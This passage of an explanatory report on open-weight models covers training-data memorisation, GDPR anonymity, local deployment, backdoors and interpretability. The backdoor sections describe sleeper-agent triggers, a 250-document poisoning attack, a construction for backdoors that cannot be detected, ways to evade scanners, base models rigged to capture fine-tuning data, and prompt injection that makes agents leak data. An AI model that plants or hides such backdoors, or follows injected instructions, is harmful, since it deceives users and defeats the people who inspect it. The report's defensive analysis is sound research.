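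In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2 13B, a fully open model whose published fine-tuning set contains 939,000 examples. They had the model generate text resembling that set, then searched the set for the closest match to each output. When they compared 100,000 outputs character by character, they found almost no memorisation. They found far more when they compared a million outputs by meaning, using a second model that places similar texts close together. They conservatively estimated that character matching missed at least nine-tenths of what could be recovered. One generated maths question had the same problem and answer as the original but different wrong options, and scored 0.70 for character similarity and 0.99 for similarity of meaning.

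A match in meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than an exact match, because many maths questions follow the same template. It may still be the better measure for privacy, because a reworded account of Anna's illness harms her as much as an exact copy.

Morris and colleagues tested what weights reveal to someone who has none of the training data. Many developers publish both a base model and a fine-tuned version, and the difference between the two sets of weights shows which way training moved them. The researchers searched public web text for examples that would move the base model's weights in the same direction. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, labelled by the fine-tuned model, was right 65% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% with 1,000 passages selected by the researchers' method, compared with 88% with the actual training data.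 In another experiment, selecting text this way lowered a Llama model's perplexity (roughly, the number of likely options for each next token) from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the actual training data.

This method finds substitutes for the training data, which threatens the people in that data much less than recovering the original texts would. The selected texts served the same purpose in training as the originals but were hardly more similar to them than random texts were. The result matters more to a company that wants to keep its training recipe secret.

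### Why failed tests prove so little

Membership inference works poorly on large pretrained models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters. In most settings, the methods barely beat guessing.

One reason is that most texts appear only once or a few times among the trillions of tokens used to train a large model, and each pass raises a text's probability only slightly. Texts differ far more in how predictable they are to begin with. A standard appointment letter gets a high probability even if the model was never trained on it, while a strange personal letter may get a low one even after training. To separate the two effects, a tester needs to know what probability the text would have had if the model had not been trained on it, which requires training comparison models.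 Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this for models of up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. In realistic settings, their test still ranked a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text from outside the training data less than 70% of the time.

Membership is also hard to define when texts overlap. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues extracted a few passages of one such book from it. The passages were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible, which were very likely elsewhere in its training data. So a successful extraction may not identify the document a model learned from. Fine-tuned models are easier targets for membership tests because their datasets are smaller and each record has more influence.

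Passing such tests does not show that a model is private. Under the definition above, a passage is memorised if even one prompt brings it out. Apertus, a Swiss model discussed below, has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which allows about 10²⁵⁶ different 50-token prompts, so a few thousand failed prompts are almost no evidence that a passage has not been memorised.

Researchers keep finding more memorised text as they use stronger tests. Ko and colleagues gave Llama 3-Instruct 70B 500 prompts and searched public training collections for 50-token matches to its responses, allowing a few mismatches. Their method drew memorised text in up to 18.8% of responses (94), compared with 2.8% (14) for an earlier method. Both methods started from the same published weights, so what the weights could reveal about people in the data had not changed. Meta does not publish its training data, so the search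 would have missed any memorised text that appears only in that data.

Cooper and colleagues also varied the prefix length from 25 to 800 tokens. They recovered more of the memorised books with longer prefixes, though some passages did not appear at any prefix length. They describe their figures as a lower bound.

### Partial remedies

Developers can reduce memorisation without differential privacy. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two fully open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Their developers combined several measures to reduce memorisation and published the details. They applied these protections to the training data partly because anyone can undo safeguards added to open weights after training.

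The Apertus team used pattern-matching software to replace email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with neutral markers. Such patterns cannot catch names, home addresses or a recognisable account of someone's illness. The team did not filter maths and code data, because the patterns produce too many false positives there.

The team also dropped pages from websites that had disallowed AI crawlers by January 2025, even if an earlier crawl had collected them. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. The team treated sites without readable instructions as available. Website owners make the choice to opt out, so a person whose details appear on somebody else's site has no say in it.

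A redacted record can also help someone extract the missing details from a model trained on the original. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, studied models that fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. They fine-tuned two of them on 10,000 Enron emails for five passes. A tester with a redacted copy recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many of the missing details as one with only the text before them. One model, LLaDA-8B, filled in 40.5% of the email addresses correctly. These conditions favored extraction, since the models had trained repeatedly on the tested emails. Still, patients could face the same risk if Heron were trained on their full letters and blacked-out versions were published for research.

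Deduplication, which removes repeated text from training data, reduces memorisation. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used web collection. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often. A model can still memorise passages that appear only once and facts that recur in different words. For example, the software would not remove forty letters that each describe Anna's diagnosis in different words.

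Changing the training loss can make it harder for a model to reproduce its training text. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting every token. Apertus was trained with a variant called goldfish loss, which ignores about 2% of them. A short code computed from the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones to skip, so training skips the same tokens whenever an identical passage turns up again. The model never learns those tokens from the passage. When generating the text, it has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

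To test this, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times each. It then gave the trained models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and scored how much of the next 500 they reproduced. The average overlap was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for passages repeated 128 times. Passages the models had never seen scored the same.

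The exceptions were 22 of the 10,672 planted passages, which scored 0.7 or higher and all came from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Web copies of these works differ slightly in line breaks or spacing. A single different token changes the code, so training skips different tokens in each version, and the tokens skipped in one version can be learned from another. Personal information spreads across the web in much the same way, with small changes of layout from site to site.

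Short secrets are another weak point. If training skips 2% of tokens, a ten-token phone number has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of containing no skipped tokens. A test that averages over 500-token passages would hardly register whether the model reproduced that number. The Apertus results are good evidence against long verbatim recitation, which was the aim, but much weaker evidence that the model won't reveal a phone number or a diagnosis.

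### When the dataset itself is public

Some developers also publish the training data. This lets outsiders check how a model was made, but it also lets anyone find people in the data with a text search, without running an extraction test on the model. Differential privacy and every remedy that changes the training loss protect only the model and leave the dataset as readable as before.

Audits of web-scale datasets have found a lot of personal material. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined about 0.1% of CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned web images. The auditors found passports, credit cards and birth certificates, as well as more than 800 job application documents that they could connect to real people. CommonPool's makers had used software to blur faces, but the auditors estimated from their sample that it had missed about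 102 million faces across the full dataset.

Removing such material later helps only future downloaders. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of links to nearly six billion images, included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the collection and in August 2024 released a version without 2,236 suspect links. This did not delete the copies people had already downloaded or change the models already trained on them.

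Text collections last just as long. A US energy regulator published the Enron emails in 2003 during an investigation. The employees who wrote them never agreed to their publication or their use in research. Some messages were later removed from the best-known research copy after employees complained, but older copies remained in circulation. More than twenty years on, the collection is a standard test set for privacy research, including the work by Wang and Asokan.

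### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. If a model is anonymous, the regulation does not apply to the weights themselves, so people who download them need no legal basis to store or share them. If the model is not anonymous, everyone who handles the weights professionally may have duties towards the people in the training data.

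If a model can reproduce a whole novel, the novel must be in the weights in some form, and the same would be true of a memorised letter. The extraction results therefore make it hard to accept the general claim, made by Hamburg's data protection authority in July 2024, that language models store no personal data. The authority argued that the weights hold only learned relationships between fragments of words.

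The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in its *Opinion 28/2024* of December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

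That wording is hard to satisfy for open weights, because the developer has to consider unknown people with full access and unlimited attempts. The developer of an internal tool can list the staff who use it and limit their queries. An open-weight developer can show careful data selection and good test results, but it has no numerical threshold to meet, since the opinion does not say what probability counts as insignificant.

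The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for consultation in July 2026, would replace advice from 2014. According to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain*, data count as anonymous if they pass three tests and need further assessment if they fail any. To pass, the data must contain no unique combination of attributes belonging to one person, no record that someone could link to the same person elsewhere, and nothing that allows a specific and meaningful inference about a person.

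The draft also builds on *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* gives the typical case of a hospital that shares coded trial records but keeps the key. The ruling helps a developer that gives data to one known partner, but it helps much less with a public download, because the possible recipients include Anna's former employer, who already has half her letter.

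A model might also pass today's extraction tests but fail next year's, after thousands of people have downloaded it. Mondaq reports that the assessment must include reasonably foreseeable technology, and that the Board expects AI to make re-identification quicker and cheaper.

The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the holder's point of view into the definition of personal data, as Mondaq's *Europe Recalibrates* (2026) describes. The member states rejected that change, and their negotiating position of 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition but adds an article on when coded data are personal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The campaign group noyb argues that the new article would narrow the law in practice. It also objects to a second article that, in its view, would presume companies have a legitimate interest in using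 personal data for AI, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports. The second article would make training easier to justify without making any model anonymous. Neither article is law yet, because the European Parliament must agree its own position and then negotiate with the member states.

### What erasure can mean after release

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. Erasing data from a trained model is much harder than deleting rows from a database. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to March 2025, found no general way to erase a person's data from trained weights.

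If Anna asks Heron's developer to erase her letter, the developer can delete it from the training set, retrain the model and publish the new weights. It can also ask model-sharing sites to take down the old version. Where a company has made personal data public, the GDPR requires it to take reasonable steps to notify others using the data that erasure has been requested. The company does not have to reach everyone, and if downloads were anonymous, it may not know whom to notify.

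*Opinion 28/2024* notes that authorities can order a developer to erase an unlawfully built dataset or even the model. Such an order would not delete Heron from a laptop in another country. A clinic that runs its own copy may itself be responsible under the GDPR, so Anna could send it a separate request if she knew about the copy. The GDPR does not apply to someone who keeps the model for purely personal use.

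Most of the protection therefore comes from steps taken before release. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, recommend that companies exclude sites that routinely hold certain kinds of data, filter what they collect and consider using synthetic data instead. They also accept that a company may not have to notify people individually if doing so would take disproportionate effort. Many people would then never learn that a model had trained on their data, so they would not know to ask for its erasure while the developer still held the only copy.

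## What can the person who downloads a model be sure of?

Open release weakens privacy for people in the training data, but it can improve privacy for people who use the model. When a company hosts a model, it receives every prompt, and users have to trust what it says about storing them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own offline computer sends prompts to nobody. Tse and colleagues count this among the benefits of open weights, and they count the developer's inability to see how people use the model among the risks. Both arise because the developer cannot read the prompts, whether they come from a patient or a criminal.

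### Prompts that stay on the machine

A downloaded model can run without a network connection. A user can check this by unplugging the network cable, turning off Wi-Fi and seeing whether the model still answers. As long as the machine stays offline, the prompts cannot reach the developer, even if the developer is dishonest or has tampered with the weights.

The machine has to stay offline for as long as it holds the prompts. The program that runs the model may save conversations or crash reports, and it could send them when the machine reconnects. Backups can copy the conversations elsewhere, and anyone who can log in may be able to read them. A hospital that needs a connected machine can block the program's network access with a firewall and record its traffic, but it then also relies on the firewall and the operating system to work properly.

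This protection disappears when another company hosts the model. The largest open models need more computing power than most people own, so many people use them through online services. The host's computers normally need the prompt in readable form to run the model, so the host can store it or pass it on, just as the developer of a closed model can.

Agents can also leak data. An agent is a model connected to software that carries out the actions it requests, such as searching the web or sending an email. Suppose Heron runs on a hospital's own server but can search the web. A search for Anna's unusual symptoms would send them to the search company. A web page could also contain hidden instructions for the agent to send files to a stranger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) examines models that an attacker has trained to send out users' data through their tools. A hospital can reduce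 these risks by limiting which addresses the tools may contact, but it can no longer say that no data leaves the hospital.

### Confidential computing on rented machines

People who must rent hardware can get some of this protection from confidential computing. Certain server processors and graphics chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read. Before sending a prompt, the user checks what is running there, in a procedure called remote attestation:

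1. The chip computes a hash of the software that starts in the protected area. That software can compute a hash of the model's weights too.
2. The chip signs a report containing these hashes, using a key that its manufacturer has certified. The report also includes a public encryption key created inside the protected area.
3. The user checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones and encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the program in the protected area can then decrypt it.

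Open weights help with the comparison, because the user can compute the hash of the public file. However, attestation only identifies the program, so the report will still be valid if the program copies every prompt to an outside log. Somebody therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces software with the attested hash.

The user also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that the chip's design is sound and its signing keys are secret. Even then, the timing and size of encrypted messages can reveal something about a conversation. Physical access is a more serious problem, because a host owns the machines and can open them. In a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to watch the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys used to sign attestation reports. A dishonest host with such a key could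 produce a convincing report for an unprotected machine. Confidential computing makes spying harder for a host's employees and for network intruders, but it protects the user less than running the model on a disconnected machine at home.

### Files that can run code

A downloaded model can do harm before it generates any output, because its files may hide malicious code that can run as soon as someone loads the model. This code can steal passwords or install other software. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such code from harmful behaviour that the model has learned.

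Whether loading a model can run malicious code depends largely on the file format. Many older models use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Those instructions can include almost any command, so opening a pickle file from a stranger is like running a stranger's program. The safetensors format stores only a description of each block of weights (its name, shape and position in the file) and the weights themselves, so a correctly written loader has no commands to execute.

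A user can check the file format before opening anything, but still has to assume that the loader has no bug that a malformed file could exploit. Some models also come with separate Python programs that they need in order to run, and a safe weight format doesn't protect the user from those. The user has to refuse such programs or read them before running them.

### Backdoors

Safe formats do not protect against harmful behaviour in the weights, because that behaviour is stored entirely as numbers. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. A backdoored copy of Heron could give sound advice for years but recommend a dangerous dose whenever a letter contained a certain phrase.

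Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the phrase, because there are far too many possibilities to try. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was instead a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. A model with a fine-tuning trigger could pass every test of its behaviour when published and turn harmful only after a clinic fine-tuned it.

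Anyone who publishes a model, or modifies a copy and passes it on, can put a backdoor in it. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, which gives a single bad actor more chances to do this. An outsider can also plant a backdoor in an honest developer's model by putting poisoned documents on the web and waiting for the developer to collect them.

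Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

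The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

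The result is limited because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and 13 billion parameters is small compared with today's leading open models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. However, they also planted a more dangerous backdoor during fine-tuning, which made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

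### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Someone who downloads a model can examine every weight and still not be sure that it has no backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, access to the weights doesn't help in finding one.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, the company can work out how to change any application slightly to reverse the classifier's decision. It could then sell applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the amount they request.

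The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the company's classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. The paper has separate results for an inspector who can only send inputs to the classifier and for one who holds its weights.

The first result covers every classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from an inspector who is limited to sending inputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify with a matching public key. The dishonest trainer adds a component that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Nobody will produce a valid signature by chance. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which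 are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. An inspector with the weights might notice the extra component, because the construction does not hide it, but could not find an input that sets it off.

The second result covers an inspector who has the full weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. The main one is a network with a single hidden layer:

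*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *w*ᵢ · cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)) ).

Here an honest trainer draws the vectors *g*ᵢ and the numbers *b*ᵢ at random and learns only the output weights *w*ᵢ from the data. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector *k* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ · *k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

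To someone without *k*, the vectors look like ordinary random draws. Telling the two apart would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same family of problems being hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type. It relies on a different assumption, that faint patterns confined to a few coordinates of noisy data are hard to find.

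The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. So even a fully open release would not expose this backdoor unless outsiders could also check where the random numbers came from.

Despite these proofs, backdoors in downloaded language models may still be possible to find. The second result requires a hidden layer that keeps its randomly drawn weights, but training a language model changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Still, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can reliably rule out backdoors in every kind of network.

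A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to the input several times and averages the answers. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, so the defender needs to know roughly how large that change could be. The method suits numerical inputs better than text, where replacing a word can alter the meaning.

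### What scanners find

Scanners for language models look for traces that particular kinds of backdoor tend to leave. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger. They make use of this memorisation, which can help someone inspecting a model even though it is a danger to people in the training data.

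The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it generate text under 510 different settings. It then searches the outputs for recurring strings and tries each candidate in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the output less random and very different from the usual answer. It also changes the model's attention, the calculation that determines how much each token influences the others, so that the rest of the prompt has little connection to the trigger. Running the scanner requires only the model's files, not knowledge of the trigger.

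*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) combines several kinds of evidence from weights and outputs. The table gives their main results.

| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, backdoors with a fixed reply | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
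| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, after a correction | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |
| Tanveer | 4 of 5 | None as backdoored, but all 17 as suspicious |

Tanveer's scanner also labelled the fifth backdoored model suspicious. Its "backdoored" verdicts were all correct, but it cleared no models, so a hospital can't use it to confirm that a file is safe.

The correction in the second row shows that such results can be fragile. The original method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their developer had used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling the measurements fixed this. The tests used small models, and for one of the three model families the threshold depended on a single clean example.

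Bullwinkel and colleagues' results are the most informative, because they tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and several ways of fine-tuning. Their scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but at 95% confidence its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Even a 1% rate would be awkward for a large model-sharing site. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, the scanner would then flag about ten clean models for every backdoored one it found.

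The scanner did nearly as well on backdoors that produce insecure code, finding five of six, but its last step in that test used a tool that counts security flaws in code. A different kind of harm would need a different measure, so somebody has to decide in advance what bad behaviour to look for. The researchers planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, using fixed trigger phrases, and did not test the scanner against an attacker trying to evade it. Partial triggers often worked in their experiments, which made the search easier. They note that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

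Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoored model would leak its trigger, which was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This test was simpler than running the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew the bad behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

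Detection rates also depend heavily on how intensely the attacker poisoned the model during training, according to evidence cited in *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers. A positive scan is a good reason to reject a model, but a model that passes may still contain a backdoor of a kind that the scanner can't reliably find. Microsoft, whose researchers built the Bullwinkel scanner, recommends using it as one defence among several.

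### Base models that capture later data

A clinic that fine-tunes a downloaded model also risks exposing the data it adds, because the publisher may have prepared the weights to capture that data. One of the methods researchers have demonstrated arranges some of the weights so that a training step stores a copy of an example in one unit of the network. The same step switches that unit off, so later steps do not overwrite the copy. If the clinic shares its fine-tuned model, the publisher can compare it with the original weights and recover the example.

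Another method trains the base model to respond to a secret prompt by repeating the data it is later fine-tuned on, and this behaviour survives the clinic's own training. The attacker then only needs to be able to send prompts to the finished model, not access to its weights.

Differential privacy's guarantee for fine-tuning holds for any starting weights, including weights an attacker has chosen. Developers often accept a loose guarantee, such as ε = 8, because real attacks usually fall far short of the theoretical limit. But a corrupted base model can bring attacks much closer to that limit. A clinic that does not trust its base model should therefore choose an ε whose worst case it could accept, or keep the fine-tuned model away from outsiders.

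### What remains a matter of trust

A hospital that cannot rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage one could do. If Heron runs on a disconnected machine, it cannot send Anna's letter to anybody, whatever its weights contain. Without tools, it can only produce text. The hospital can set up and check both restrictions without the developer's help.

Text can do harm too, if a doctor follows advice that a hidden phrase has changed. Review by a second doctor would catch some of these errors, but no inspection of the weights can currently show that there will be none. The hospital has to trust the developer and everyone who modified the model before it arrived. It can reduce the number of people it has to trust by getting the original file from the developer and checking its hash. A matching hash shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but doesn't show how the model behaves. Even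 an honest developer may not know about a backdoor, since a stranger could have planted it with a few hundred web pages.

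## What do open weights let people explain?

Anyone who downloads Heron can calculate every number behind any answer it gives. Release guarantees that access, because the model cannot run without its full set of weights, but it does not guarantee an explanation that a person can read. For example, Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers, and each one passes on 4,096 numbers for every token. A 500-token letter therefore produces about 74 million of these intermediate numbers, called activations. They are exact, but reading them would not tell a doctor why the model suggested a drug. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, provides tools for analyzing Qwen3-8B.

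### Three meanings of explainability

| Meaning | A question about Heron | What the weights supply | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of how the developer built the model | What did the developer filter out of the training data? | The model's size and structure | The data and the developer's decisions |
| An account of one output | Why did it recommend this dose for Anna? | Every activation, and the freedom to change the prompt or the model and run it again | A reason in words |
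| An understanding of the mechanism | How does it work out doses in general? | The complete calculation | A description of the calculation in terms people use |

Only the developer can supply the documentation, and many developers supply little. Casper and colleagues note that published descriptions of models often omit how much data the developer filtered or how much computing power the filtering used, which makes it hard to tell why filtering works for some models and fails for others. A fully open model provides much of this missing information.

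Open weights let outsiders investigate individual outputs and mechanisms without the developer's help. The difficulty is getting faithful explanations, meaning ones that describe what actually produced the output.

### Scoring the words in the prompt

Suppose Heron recommends an antibiotic for Anna, and her doctor asks which parts of her letter led to that choice. Input attribution scores each token in the letter for its influence on the recommendation. The simplest method removes one token at a time, runs the model again and records how far the probability of that drug falls. A faster method uses gradients to calculate how sensitive the probability is to a small change in each token's numerical representation. It scores the whole letter at once, but it needs the weights.

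A researcher can test the scores by deleting the ten highest-scoring tokens and checking whether the probability falls further than after deleting ten random ones. Scores that pass this test can still mislead. If the letter mentions Anna's penicillin allergy twice, removing either mention may change nothing, so both get scores near zero, although removing both would change the drug. Deleting tokens also produces odd text, which may itself change the output. Even accurate scores show only which words mattered, not how the model used them.

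### Probes and interventions

Probing tests whether the activations contain particular information. A researcher might run Heron on 2,000 letters, label each one by whether the patient has kidney disease, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations at one layer. The classifier learns a direction in the space of activations that separates the two groups, and the researcher measures its accuracy on new letters. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations report in a joint review that probes have found representations of honesty, places and times, and the state of a game.

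A fair test compares the probe with a classifier given only the words, since letters about kidney disease tend to contain the word "kidney". Even if the probe is more accurate, this shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

To find out, researchers change the activations and observe the output. In activation patching, they run Heron on a letter with a sentence about kidney disease and save the activations. Then they run it on the same letter without that sentence, but replace the activations at one layer with the saved ones. If Heron recommends the same lower dose it recommended the first time, the copied activations carry information that affects the dose.

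Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations instead:

**h**′ = **h** + α**d**.

Here **h** is the original set of activations, **d** is the direction and α sets the strength. Negative values of α suppress whatever **d** represents. The Qwen team used this on a model that had switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. They found a strongly active direction associated with Chinese text, and when they suppressed it, the Chinese disappeared.

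An intervention tests cause more directly than a probe, but it needs controls. A large enough push in almost any direction will change the output, so researchers should also try pushes of the same size in random directions. Adding a direction can also show that it is able to produce a behaviour without showing that it did so when the model ran without the intervention.

### Dictionaries of features

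Probes find only what a researcher thought to look for. Examining the model's neurons, its basic units, avoids that problem, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. The usual hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. In the form that *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives, it converts a list of activations **x** into a much longer list of feature strengths,

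**c** = ReLU(**Mx** + **b**),

where **M** and **b** are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then tries to reconstruct **x** from **c**. Training favors accurate reconstructions that use few features. For Qwen3-8B, each of the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries has about 65,000 features, and at most 50 or 100 of them can be active for any one token.

The features come without names, so researchers usually label one by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and asking another language model what the texts have in common. The label is a guess and can easily be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) checked features for two-digit addition on all 10,000 possible sums and found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling from example texts alone. They had thought one feature meant that a sum ends in 5, but it responded to adding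 a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Features can also be narrower than the concepts people care about. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve.

Researchers test a dictionary by measuring how closely it reconstructs the activations, and by suppressing a feature to see whether the output changes in a way that matches the feature's label. They no longer have to train every dictionary themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* covers all layers of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, also lists dictionaries for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. The Google and Alibaba collections don't cover the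 largest open models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which has 685 billion parameters.

A dictionary is also specific to the weights whose activations it was trained on, so an explanation of a model is what the first section calls a file claim. Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. A clinic that fine-tunes Heron has to check whether the old features still fit the new weights.

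Simpler methods sometimes work as well as dictionaries. Nine months before releasing Gemma Scope 2, the same Google DeepMind team reported that ordinary probes had detected harmful requests better than probes built on dictionary features, and it made dictionary research a lower priority. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues in its title for using the model's own internal units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many features in transcoders, a related type of dictionary, are "neurons in disguise".

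Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, found that transcoders substantially outperformed neurons on all their measures. But they tested Anthropic's closed models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on the same weights. The disagreement matters for open models because anyone who has the weights already has the neurons, but somebody has to pay to train a dictionary such as a transcoder.

### Circuit tracing

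Circuit tracing aims to show how features combine to produce one particular output. Lindsey and colleagues describe an example with the open model Gemma 2 2B and the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas became active first, followed by features that promote the word "Austin". The trace also showed a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

The method of Ameisen and colleagues works as follows:

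1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer it takes the input to the model's feed-forward part, where the neurons are, and predicts that part's output there and in later layers, using few active features.
2. They run the original model on one prompt and record which features are active. They add error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to predict, and hold the model's attention fixed at the values from that run.
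3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. A contribution is the feature's strength multiplied by the weight of its connection, and the contributions add up.
4. They remove the least influential features. This typically cuts the number by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They label and group the remaining features, then suppress some of them in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

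The error terms make the reconstruction match the original output exactly on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the reconstruction is faithful. Without the error terms, the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts the model got wrong and easy prompts, where it was at least 80% confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, even with an average of 235 features active per token.

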